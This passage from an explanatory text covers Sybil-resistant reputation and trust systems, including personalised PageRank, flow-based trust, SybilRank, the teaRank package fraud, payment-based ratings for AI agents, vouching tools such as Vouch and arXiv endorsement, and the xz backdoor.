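Here $n$ is the number of accounts and $\alpha$ is the chance of a restart at each step, usually about 0.15. The sum runs over every account $u$ that trusts $v$, and $k(u)$ is the number of accounts that $u$ trusts. A link from a high-scoring account is therefore worth more than a link from a low-scoring one, and an account that trusts many others passes only a small share of its score to each. To find the scores, a program starts every account at $1/n$ and repeatedly applies the formula to all of them until the scores barely change.

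The weakness is the term $\alpha/n$, which gives every account some trust even if no one trusts it. Suppose an attacker with no attack edges opens 1,000 accounts that all trust one account, M. Each has a score of $0.15/n$ and passes on 85% of it, so M receives about $127.5/n$. All scores add up to 1, so the average is $1/n$, and M has about 128 times the average. If M trusts the 1,000 accounts in return, the walker keeps returning to M, whose score rises to about 460 times the average.

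### Restarting from trusted seeds

The remedy is to stop giving trust to everyone. A *trusted seed* is an account that the system takes as trustworthy at the start and from which it passes trust on. In personalised PageRank, the walker restarts only at seeds:

$$r(v) = \alpha\, s(v) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{k(u)}$$

The value $s(v)$ is 1 divided by the number of seeds if $v$ is a seed, and 0 otherwise. The seeds can be a fixed list for the whole site or a single viewer. If the seed is a single viewer, the scores show how much trust reaches each account from that viewer.

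Without an attack edge, the walker never reaches the attacker's accounts and they all score 0. With one attack edge, from an honest account $u$, their combined score cannot exceed

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{r(u)}{k(u)}$$

because the walker crosses that link only so often and stays for an average of $1/\alpha$, or about seven, steps before restarting. If $u$ has 0.2% of all trust and trusts ten accounts, the attacker gets at most 0.11% of it, whether they run one account or a million.

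In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which used this method against web spam, starting from a small set of pages that human experts had checked. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied it to file-sharing networks, where fake files were spreading. Each user's computer rates the others by how many good and bad files it has downloaded from them, and scales its ratings to add up to 1 so that nobody gains influence by giving very high ratings. The algorithm combines these ratings into one score for each computer, starting from a few computers trusted in advance.

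Seeds limit what the attacker's accounts receive in total, but one of those accounts can still get more than its fair share. Suppose M and one Sybil account trust only each other. A walker who arrives at M bounces between the two until the next restart, so M scores 3.6 times as much as an honest account that received the same trust but whose walkers never returned. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) identifies this kind of loop as a weakness of personalised PageRank. *MeritRank* (2022) also finds that personalised scores remain open to Sybil attacks, and aims to limit the gains from such attacks rather than prevent them.

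### Limiting the flow

Another approach gives each link a capacity and scores an account or post by the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the viewer. Fake accounts can add links among themselves, but any trust they receive must still pass through the attack edges.

Suppose Ana wants to choose between two posts. She trusts Ben and Cal with a capacity of 2 each. Ben trusts Eva and Fay, and Cal trusts Gus and Mal, with a capacity of 1 each. Mal is an attacker who has linked to 1,000 Sybil accounts with enormous capacities. Eva, Fay and Gus like post A, and the 1,000 Sybil accounts like post B. Each like can carry one unit of flow to its post.

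| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval count | 3 | 1,000 |
| Flow from Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Flow from Ana if Mal opens 9,000 more accounts | 3 | 1 |
| Flow from Ana if Ben is also tricked into trusting a Sybil account | 3 | 2 |

Post A gets one unit through each of its three supporters. Every path to post B runs through the link from Cal to Mal, which carries one unit, so post B gets at most one unit. The largest flow always equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links that separates the viewer from the target (the max-flow min-cut theorem). Ana's own links have a total capacity of 4, so no post can score more than 4 for her.

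The calculation works only if the likes share the same capacity. If Ana's software scored each Sybil account separately, each would score 1, and the scores would again add up to 1,000. Stannat and colleagues show that in flow-based reputation, no Sybil account can outscore its creator, but the sum of the Sybil accounts' scores can grow without limit.

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999, decided whom to accept as a member by calculating flow from a few seeds through the certifications members gave one another. Each account had a capacity that decreased with distance from the seeds. An account used one unit of the flow it received to be accepted and could pass the rest to people it had certified. If an honest member with a capacity of 5 certified an attacker, at most four units could reach the attacker's accounts, so at most four of them were accepted.

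### Detecting a cluster of fakes

SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank use the same bottleneck to find fake accounts on social networks, where both sides usually have to accept a friendship. They assume that honest accounts form one well-connected region and that only a few attack edges join it to the fake accounts.

In SybilGuard (2006), each account fixes a random rule for passing routes along, so that a route arriving from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. Two routes that take the same link in the same direction therefore merge and stay merged. To judge a stranger, an account compares its route with the stranger's and accepts the stranger if the two cross. Long routes from honest accounts nearly always cross. Routes from Sybil accounts have to leave through an attack edge, where they merge, so only a limited number of Sybil accounts can look distinct. The limit for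 each attack edge is roughly the length of the route, or about 2,000 Sybil accounts in a network of a million accounts. SybilLimit (2008) cuts this to about ten by using many short routes instead of one long one.

SybilRank (2012) works more like PageRank. It assigns trust to some seed accounts and spreads it along friendships, stopping after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. By then trust has spread fairly evenly among honest accounts, but little has crossed the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, since popular accounts collect more of it, and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff inspect the lowest-ranked ones.

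SybilRank also has unusually good evidence from practice. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao et al., 2012) reports a test on Tuenti, then a large Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, whereas only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected because of user reports were fake.

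### Why a score needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric score can resist Sybil accounts, so the failure of ordinary PageRank is general. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so swapping account names would not change the results. "Useful" here excludes scores that give every account the same result, which resist manipulation because they contain no information.

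This is because an attacker could copy the entire network, creating a fake account for every real one and a fake link for every real link. The copy of the highest-ranked account would have the same position in the fake network as the original has in the real one. A symmetric score must therefore treat them equally, which gives the attacker an account tied for first place. In practice an attacker needs far fewer accounts. According to the lecture slides of Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if each attacker can add only one fake account.

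A score that starts from a particular viewer or set of seeds avoids the problem, because nobody at the starting point trusts the copied network. The theorem requires only that the score not treat all accounts alike, and a shared list of seeds meets that requirement, although Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes full personalisation as necessary for a Sybil-proof system.

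Even then, the protection can be partial. Loiseau distinguishes between raising one's own score and rising in the ranking, and reports that flow scores prevent the first but not the second. Suppose Ana trusts Mal with a capacity of 2 and Gus with 1, and Mal trusts Gus with 2. Gus scores 3 and Mal scores 2. If Mal stops trusting Gus, Gus falls to 1 and Mal moves ahead without having gained any trust. (Stannat and colleagues describe flow scores as safe in both senses, but this example supports Loiseau.)

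Ranking accounts by the length of the shortest path from the viewer prevents both kinds of manipulation. Any account that can lengthen the shortest path to a rival is already closer to the viewer than the rival is. But this method ignores the amount of support, so a friend of one of the viewer's friends ranks the same as a friend of fifty of them.

### The attack on teaRank

An open-source funding project called tea planned to pay the maintainers of free software in its own cryptocurrency, according to how much other software depends on their work. It measured this with teaRank, a version of PageRank without seeds. The walker moves from each package to one of the packages it depends on, and restarts at a random package.

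The tea developers foresaw that people might create many packages that depend on one target, or long chains of packages. They tracked both and flagged a package as possible spam if it passed secret thresholds. But Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, found that most of the packages with the highest teaRanks had since disappeared from npm, the main registry of JavaScript software, or been replaced with placeholders. Where records survived, the packages had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

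To estimate the scale of the attack, the researchers looked for recent packages on tea with few versions and at least one other sign of fakery, such as having been removed by npm or relying almost entirely on packages that appeared within four weeks of it. They also counted every package that depended on a fake one as fake, for a total of 71,710 packages, or 2% of everything on npm. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes, which makes it unlikely that more than 3% of the 71,710 were genuine. The true number of fakes was probably higher, since npm had already deleted many.

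Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fake. This matters beyond tea because security researchers have used such lists as samples of trustworthy software. When Swierzy and colleagues also counted indirect dependents, none of the top 1,000 was fake, presumably because so much real software is built on the same few basic packages. Getting a fake package into that ranking is harder, but an attacker with more fake packages could still do it.

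At the time of the study, tea was still a test network whose tokens had no value, so people created all these packages in the hope of later payment. The researchers reconstructed teaRank's hidden settings by trial and found that the restart chance was probably 0.6 or more, much higher than usual. At 0.6, 1,000 fake packages that depend only on a target would give it about 240 times the average score. The figure would still be 128 times at 0.15, so changing the settings would not have removed the need for seeds.

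Swierzy and colleagues suggest that funders assemble a set of projects confirmed to be genuine, which they call trust anchors, and check whether any of these depend on an applicant's project, directly or through other packages. A fake package can easily depend on a famous one, but its author has to persuade or deceive somebody before a famous package will depend on it. But they see no way to prevent fraud if payments are based directly on any of the measures they studied.

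### Payments as evidence of trust

Payments are harder to fake than follows if money actually changes hands. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a payment-based rating system for AI agents that buy services from one another. The researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital dollar most of these agents use. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, from March to August 2026, on x402, a system that lets software pay for web services per use. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

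Anduin rates a provider through a chain of four parties. It starts from a buyer and finds the providers that buyer already pays, then other buyers who pay those same providers, and then the other providers those buyers pay. The amounts paid set the capacities of the links in the chain. A scammer can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay the scammer's own service, which costs only network fees because the money comes back. But to appear in a real buyer's network, the fake buyers must pay a provider that the real buyer uses, and the scammer doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a scammer who spends $m$ dollars this way cannot get a rating higher than $m$, however many fake buyers they create.

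They tested three versions. The strict version is the flow calculation from Ana's example, and its ratings cannot exceed what the buyer has spent. A summed version gives each intermediate buyer a separate copy of the real buyer's capacity, so support from several buyers adds up. A pooled version lets the intermediate buyers share those copies. Suppose a buyer has paid a provider $4. One intermediate buyer has paid $8 each to that provider and the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The candidate's rating is 4 in the strict version, 5 in the summed version and 8 in the pooled version.

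The researchers judged accuracy by building ratings from the payments up to 21 June and checking which new provider each buyer paid next. They judged security by calculating the cheapest way to put a scammer's service at the top of every buyer's list, or in the top 25. The 813 buyers in the test had spent $41,331 in total over the previous 90 days.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's actual choice first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
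|---|---|---|---|
| Count all buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The strict version is the safest in principle but loses most of its accuracy at the top of the list. For 78% of buyers, many candidates reached the buyer's spending limit and tied. The pooled version is nearly as accurate as counting buyers with a provider in common, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. A plain count of buyers looks very expensive to manipulate only because one provider was far ahead of the rest, but a place in the top 25 costs $310.

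In the pooled version, first place costs $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers spent. That would stop a scammer who expected to take less than that from them, but it offers little protection if the service could steal something worth more than its fee. Attackers can also choose their targets, and reaching first place for the largest buyer alone, who had spent $12,612, costs only $291.

The security results also depend on the scammer owning none of the providers that the buyer already pays. Suppose a scammer sets up a cheap service that works, and the buyer once spends $1 on it. By the paper's formulas, each fake buyer can then add up to $1 to the scammer's rating in the summed and pooled versions, and each costs the scammer only two network fees, about three cents. The strict version would still limit the scammer's total gain to $1. A patient attacker could probably get that first dollar, so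 the more accurate versions may be much cheaper to defeat than the table indicates.

The test measures which service a buyer chose next, not the quality of that service. It could include only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the data, since most bought nothing in the following month.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to limit losses directly. An agent can pay another only if enough trust capacity connects them, and the payment ties up that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while a bad report destroys the capacity. At any moment, the honest agents can therefore lose no more than the total capacity of the attack edges. In a simulation of Ana's problem with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts behind a single link of capacity 1, the amount at risk stayed at 1, whereas it rose to 10,000 under two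 scoring rules based on counts.

This limit applies at any one moment. If buyers fail to report fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and a scammer can use it to cause further losses. Dishonest buyers can also destroy capacity that honest agents rely on by giving good sellers bad reports. AgentValve limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what those buyers have paid to honest agents.

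### When honest people trust strangers

All these guarantees depend on the number of attack edges, which real people readily create. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf and colleagues (2011) ran 102 automated profiles on Facebook for about eight weeks. People accepted up to 80% of the profiles' friend requests, and were more likely to accept if they already had friends in common with the profile. If each friendship lets in ten Sybil accounts, as SybilLimit's results suggest, an operator who makes 1,000 friends can get about 10,000 accounts accepted. Fake accounts can now write relevant, friendly replies, which should make it even easier to get their friend requests accepted.

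Fake accounts also may not form the separate cluster that these methods look for. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang et al., 2011) found that most fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, had friends among ordinary users and few links to one another. An algorithm that looks for a dense region behind a narrow bottleneck would miss them, but a flow limit would still restrict how much influence each account had.

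Honest people can form separate clusters too. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi et al. model the network as an honest region and a Sybil region with few links between them, but acknowledge a significant gap in the theory's assumptions. Real networks contain many communities, and a group of people who share a minority language may have as few links to the seeds as a group of fake accounts does. Alvisi et al. therefore aim only to find a set of accounts that a given user can safely trust, rather than classify every account.

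These methods make much of the existing trade in fake approval useless. Buying 1,000 followers from throwaway accounts adds no trust, because nobody trusts those accounts. Likes from autolikers can still get through, because they come from accounts with real friends, and no calculation on the graph can detect that the owners didn't mean them. A follow sold by a real user is an attack edge that can get through for the same reason.

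### Choosing seeds and admitting newcomers

Whoever picks a fixed list of seeds decides where trust begins. If one of 100 seeds belongs to an attacker, personalised PageRank can give the attacker's accounts up to 1% of all trust. On a site with a million users, that is as much as 10,000 average users have. More seeds reduce the damage from each mistake but are harder to check. Publishing the list shows attackers whom to befriend, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the choice was fair. AgentValve assumes that its starting accounts are honest.

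Seeds also need to be spread widely enough to reach every honest community, or the algorithm will treat the communities they miss as suspicious. Digg's list of 1,000 people, for example, was a reasonable guide to what people in AI were discussing but would have been a poor starting point for ranking gardening advice.

New users have no links and so no score. Anduin cannot rate anything for a buyer with no past payments, and a new provider has no rating until one of the intermediate buyers tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, which brings back the human selection the system was meant to avoid. AgentValve lets a new seller pay a nonrefundable fee for an equal amount of starting trust. An attacker can do the same, but each dollar of capacity costs a dollar, however many accounts the attacker opens.

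Sparse networks cause similar problems for established users. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum payments and tried random payments between them. For 44% of the payments, no set of routes had enough capacity, and even with the loosest limits on routes, only 50% went through. On denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through. A young market must therefore either block many honest payments or accept more risk.

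Anduin had more candidate providers when it used a longer payment history. Its list included the buyer's next choice for 70.5% of buyers with 15 days of payments and 90.7% with 90 days. But longer lists make it harder to pick the right provider, and the pooled version was most accurate with 30 days, when it ranked the buyer's choice first 24.7% of the time.

### Scores that differ by viewer

If scores start from each viewer, two people can see different ratings for the same product. This makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to get close to each viewer in the network separately. It also makes the scores harder to check. A seller with a low rating may not be able to find out why, and a researcher cannot compare the platform's figures with a public record unless the network is public, as it is for payments on a blockchain.

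Personal scores also take more computing. Anduin's strict and pooled versions run a separate flow calculation for every candidate on a buyer's list, which averages 381 providers. This is manageable for a market with a few thousand established providers but would be a heavy load for a social network ranking millions of posts. A shared list of seeds needs only one calculation for everybody but gives much more power to the people who choose the seeds.

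An AI assistant that recommends products to strangers also needs a starting point. It could use the purchases and contacts of the person asking, if that person shares them, or a list its developer has chosen. Without either, it would have to rely on public counts.

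## Admitting people on another member's word

A newcomer to a trust network has no links and therefore no score. A member can change this with a *vouch*, an explicit statement that another person should be let in or trusted. People follow accounts out of curiosity and pay sellers to get goods, but a vouch has no purpose except to endorse someone, so a community can hold the voucher responsible for it.

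Any vouching system needs rules on who may vouch, what the newcomer may then do, what the voucher risks and how somebody can withdraw the vouch. Open-source software projects have been working on such rules since AI tools began flooding them with code that looks finished but often isn't.

### Vouch, a tool for software projects

Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects by opening a *pull request*. A maintainer, one of the people in charge, reviews the code and either merges it into the project or rejects it. Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, maintains Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. Before AI he might get one bad pull request every six months, but by 2025 it felt like one every other week, he says in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. In August 2025 he began requiring contributors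 to disclose their use of AI. In January 2026 he banned AI pull requests that did not address an issue the project had already accepted, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. In February he released a tool called Vouch, and Ghostty adopted it on 15 February.

In the documentation for *Vouch*, Hashimoto explains that for over twenty years, the effort of understanding a project and writing a change kept out most unqualified people. AI tools removed that effort, much as software had removed the effort of voting on Digg.

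Vouch keeps its list in a plain text file inside the project, with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow. Anyone missing from the file is "unknown". When someone opens a pull request, a script looks up the author. It lets through vouched people, bots and anyone who can already edit the code, and it can close all other requests. A project can also choose a milder setting that blocks only denounced people.

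To vouch for a newcomer, a maintainer writes "vouch" in a comment under the newcomer's message, and the script updates the file. "Denounce" blocks the person, and "unvouch" makes them unknown again. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), these commands work by default for anyone whose role in the project is sorting incoming reports or higher. Newcomers admitted this way cannot vouch for others, and a reviewer still has to approve their code, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Later in February, Hashimoto let projects keep a separate list of people allowed to vouch, and added the same check for bug reports and other issues.

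Under the tool's rules, a maintainer risks nothing by vouching for someone. The file has no field for who vouched, so a project that wanted to hold a careless maintainer responsible would have to search the file's comments and edit history.

The requirements for newcomers are deliberately low. In Hashimoto's own projects, they only have to introduce themselves and describe what they would like to contribute. A chatbot could write that introduction, but a maintainer still saves time by reading three sentences from a stranger instead of a thousand lines of code, even if the stranger has nothing useful to contribute. So the tool mainly protects reviewers' time and gives little evidence about anyone's character.

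### Who adopted it

Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars for Vouch eleven days after Hashimoto published it, but its use has been much narrower than that suggests. Besides Ghostty, the chip maker NVIDIA's OpenShell project requires first-time contributors to be vouched for, though it is unclear whether OpenShell runs Hashimoto's software or its own. Members of Plone, a project that makes software for managing websites, discussed adopting Vouch after stevepiercy proposed it in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. Another member suggested starting with the documentation.

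At OpenShell, a newcomer opens a discussion saying what they want to change and why. They must write the request without AI. A maintainer approved dvavili's *Vouch request* with a one-word comment, and dvavili could then submit code. On 18 March 2026, an automated check wrongly closed a pull request from someone with an NVIDIA email address and asked them to find a maintainer to vouch for them (Kh4L (2026), in *fix(sandbox): rotate openshell.log daily, keep 3 files*). The script was meant to exempt NVIDIA staff but lacked permission to see private memberships, so it did not recognize them. A maintainer fixed it the same day.

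Hashimoto says he has heard of positive results from other projects but gives no figures. Even with figures, Vouch's effect would be hard to measure, because projects that adopt it usually tighten other rules around the same time.

Vouch is part of a wider change. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and communities and found that they were moving from reviewing submitted code to controlling what may be submitted. Some projects go further than Vouch does. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, describe five that restrict outside code while their own maintainers make heavy use of AI. Of the five, only Ghostty relies on vouches. OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts outside code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird does not accept public pull requests.

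### Vouching on arXiv, Lobsters, Bluesky and PGP

Other communities began using vouches for different reasons, and some have done so for decades.

| | Who may vouch | What the newcomer gains | What the voucher risks | How a vouch ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch | Maintainers and people they choose | May submit code for review | Nothing | A maintainer removes or denounces the person |
| arXiv | Authors with enough recent papers in the subject | May submit papers in that subject | The right to endorse | arXiv suspends the author's right to submit |
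| Lobsters | Members | A full account | The right to invite, and public embarrassment | Moderators ban the account |
| Bluesky | Organisations that Bluesky selects | A blue tick | Their status as a verifier | The verifier or Bluesky removes the tick |
| PGP | Anyone | Others may accept that a key is theirs | Nothing formal | The signer publishes a cancellation, which others may never see |

arXiv is the site where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Since 2004 it has asked new authors for an endorsement in the subject they want to post in. An endorser does not review the paper, but should know the author or look at the work and judge whether it belongs there. For years most academics never had to ask anyone, because an email address at a recognised university was usually enough. On 21 January 2026,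 as low-quality and AI-written submissions grew, arXiv stopped accepting the address alone. New authors now also need an earlier arXiv paper in the same area, or else a personal endorsement from an established author.

This change shifted the work of checking from arXiv to its authors. A doctoral student with an experienced supervisor will hardly notice, since the supervisor can endorse them in a minute. Someone at a small college where nobody posts to arXiv has to write to strangers, who also receive such requests from cranks.

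Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers that opened in 2012, grows by invitation. Every profile shows who invited that member, and the site publishes the whole invitation tree. If ten accounts keep voting for the same website, anyone can check whether one person invited all ten. This record, which Vouch's file lacks, makes voting rings easier to find.

In April 2025 Bluesky introduced trusted verifiers, selected organisations that can confirm accounts. The *New York Times*, for example, can vouch for its own reporters. Such a vouch is better informed than most, because the newspaper knows who its staff are. A reader who taps the blue tick sees which organisation gave it. But the tick confirms only an identity, and anyone can post without one.

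The most ambitious plan was Phil Zimmermann's for PGP, an encryption program he released in 1991. Each user has a public key that others use to send them secret messages, so a sender has to be sure that the key belongs to the person named on it. Zimmermann wanted users to check and sign one another's keys, without any central authority. By default GnuPG, a free version of the program, accepts a stranger's key if it has signatures from one person the user fully trusts or three people the user partly trusts.

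This "web of trust" stayed small partly because careful signing meant meeting in person and comparing identity documents. The software was also hard to use. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested PGP on twelve people in 1999, only a third managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes. Messaging apps later handled keys automatically, and most people were content with that. In 2019, attackers attached huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, which made GnuPG freeze when it loaded them. GnuPG responded by ignoring other people's signatures on keys from public servers by default, so the web of trust lost its easiest way to spread.

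Groups that have a strong need for the web of trust still use it. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, requires new developers to have keys that existing developers have signed.

PGP signatures confirm who owns a key, but not whether the owner is honest or competent. johnfrombluff (2025), in *Six degrees of separation*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, proposed a web of trust like PGP's because it may soon be impossible to spot code or emails written by AI. Another reader in the discussion objected that trust is not transitive. That reader trusts one person's opinion on food and another's on music, but neither kind of trust extends to those people's friends. GnuPG partly allows for this, because its users decide separately whether a key is genuine and whether its owner can be relied on to check other keys. But deciding separately is more work, which is another reason few people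 bothered.

### Four generations of invitations

Suppose a site starts with 1,000 honest members and every member invites three people. Honest members mistakenly send 2% of their invitations to bad actors, who use all of theirs on more bad accounts. The share of honest people in generation $g$ is then $0.98^g$, because every invitation in the chain leading to an honest account must have gone to an honest person.

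| Generation | People invited | Bad actors whom honest members invited | Bad actors whom other bad actors invited | Bad actors as a share of the generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 60 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9,000 | 176 | 180 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 27,000 | 519 | 1,069 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 81,000 | 1,525 | 4,763 | 7.8% |
| Total | 120,000 | 2,280 | 6,012 | 6.9% |

Honest members mistakenly let in 2,280 bad actors, who then let in nearly three times as many more. Early mistakes do the most damage, because a bad actor in the first generation has 39 accounts below them by the fourth.

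A public tree lets moderators remove a whole branch at once. If they identify the 60 bad actors in the first generation and remove them along with everyone below them, 60 decisions remove 2,400 bad accounts. Doing the same for the 176 bad actors whom honest members invited in the second generation brings the total to about 4,700, more than half of all the bad accounts. Branches are also easier to notice than single accounts. If moderators have a 10% chance of catching any one bad account, they have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one in a branch of 40.

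After catching an account in the fourth generation, moderators still have to decide how far up the tree to remove accounts. Suppose they go up to the honest first-generation member who mistakenly invited a bad actor, and remove that member's whole branch. The branch contains 40 accounts, of which about 26 are honest and 14 bad on average. Thirteen of the 14 are the bad actor and the 12 accounts below. Removing the whole branch instead of only those 13 accounts therefore catches about one more bad account and expels about 26 honest people.

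Attackers can also make removing a branch harmful by inviting genuine people. If every bad actor gives one invitation in three to an honest stranger, the branch that starts with a first-generation bad actor holds about 25 honest accounts and 15 bad ones. Removing it would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong except accept an invitation. A fairer response is to stop the whole branch from inviting anyone and judge each member on their own behaviour, but this takes moderators much more time. Asking each member to find a new sponsor takes less time, but is hardest on people who knew nobody else on the site.

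Vouch avoids the problem because newcomers cannot vouch. If maintainers admitted the same 120,000 people with the same 2% error rate, they would let in 2,400 bad actors instead of 8,292. But they would have to write all 120,000 vouches themselves, so the rule suits a software project better than a social network.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each member may vouch for only a limited number of newcomers a year, and newcomers cannot vouch while on probation. If probation lasted a year, an attacker would need at least three years to get from the first generation to the fourth. Members would also lose some of their own reputation if a newcomer they vouched for turned out to be a Sybil account or part of a voting ring.

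### Newcomers without contacts

The people most likely to need a vouch often know nobody who can give one. Robles and German note that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, so a group that admits its own acquaintances may reproduce its existing make-up. Because future maintainers come from today's contributors, the effect can last for years. They also point out that outsiders lose influence over the software. A user who needed an unusual feature could once write it and hope that maintainers would accept it, but under a closed system the user can only ask for it.

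GitHub similarly warned in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Even so, since February 2026 it has let maintainers turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators.

Hashimoto's easy introduction is reasonable for Ghostty because a stranger can write one without having contacts. The scientific publishing proposal includes other ways to gain entry, such as proof of personhood and recognition that a newcomer earns independently. It rules out an entry fee, which would exclude researchers with little money.

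Another option is to check the work instead of the person. In *Limiting PR creation to "verified" contributors/collaborators*, developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, describe an automatic check that closes a pull request unless it links to an accepted ticket, includes a real description, and has a completed checklist and statement about AI use. Contributors don't need to know a member to pass, though a capable AI agent can fill in a form too. Checking the work also addresses a problem that a vouch cannot, which is that knowing the contributor now reveals less about how they made a particular contribution (*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, 2026). A trusted developer may submit code that an agent wrote, and a stranger may have checked every line by hand.

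### Sold vouches and shared blacklists

A member who can vouch without risk can profit from selling vouches at any price. Suppose instead that a seller's membership is worth $200 to them, and moderators trace and punish 5% of the sales. Each sale then costs the seller $10 on average, so any price above $10 is a profit. Friends may also trade vouches without paying each other, which is harder to detect because people who vouch for each other often do know each other.

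Vouch can read other projects' lists, so one project can automatically admit a person whom another trusts. Its author, mitchellh, hopes that vouches and denouncements will eventually spread between projects with shared values. In *Show HN*, rosslazer built an index that collects every Vouch file on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. One reader objected that anybody could create a set of projects and vouch for themselves. Star weighting is a weak defence against that, since people can buy stars too. The reader suggested a score like PageRank, which is also vulnerable to fake accounts unless it starts from trusted seeds. The index contains few files because, as rosslazer acknowledged, few projects use Vouch.

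Shared denouncements can do more harm than shared vouches. A mistaken vouch lets one person submit code that somebody will still review, but a mistaken denouncement may shut an honest person out of every project that shares the list. If a contributor works on ten projects, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of denouncing them by mistake, the contributor has about a 1% chance of losing access to one of the ten. If all ten share their lists, the contributor has the same 1% chance of losing access to all of them.

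Mistakes of this kind are likely because maintainers often have to guess. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found cases in which maintainers marked or closed a pull request with no reason except that it looked AI-made. Doing so may be a sensible use of one maintainer's time, but the decision is poor evidence for another project that never saw the code. Vouch lets a maintainer record a reason but does not require one, and it has no procedure for appeals. A project that imports someone else's list would be safer treating a denouncement as a reason to look more closely rather than as a ban.

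### The xz backdoor

Vouching is weakest against an attacker who is willing to earn the vouch. For years Lasse Collin maintained xz, a set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux, almost alone. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, almost unknown before or since, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been having mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code to the project and publish new versions.

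In February 2024, a little over two years after those first contributions, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor hidden partly in files that looked like test data. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on a server through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, before the new version reached the stable releases of the major Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the Jia Tan account.

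Any of the vouching rules described above would have admitted Jia Tan. The account had done good work for a long time, and the person best placed to judge that work trusted it. Requiring more than one voucher might not have helped, because the accounts that pressed Collin with complaints were probably Sybil accounts and could also have vouched for Jia Tan. Once Jia Tan was a maintainer, the remaining protection, review by somebody else, was largely gone.

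The attack took patience but may not have been expensive. A full-time developer at $150,000 a year would have cost about $340,000 over 27 months, and the work probably took far less than full time. Secret access to a large number of the world's servers would be worth much more than that to a government or a criminal group. AI coding agents lower the cost further, since one operator could now contribute usefully to dozens of projects at once and wait to see which ones offered more access.

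Probation and invitation limits only make an attacker like this wait longer. Freund found the backdoor by examining how the software behaved, without needing to know anything about its author. In response to his report, GitHub suspended both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts, then restored Collin's a few days later.

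## Weighing voters by their record and by agreement across opposed groups

A vouch determines whether someone gets in, but it is weak evidence of what they will do afterwards, as the xz case showed. After admitting members, a platform can also give more weight to those whose earlier votes or sales turned out well. Or it can give the most weight to approval shared by people who normally disagree with each other.

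### Turning a record into a weight

A *reputation* is a score that a system computes from an account's past behaviour and from what others have reported about it. One of the simplest formulas comes from the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. An account with $r$ good reports and $s$ bad ones scores

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

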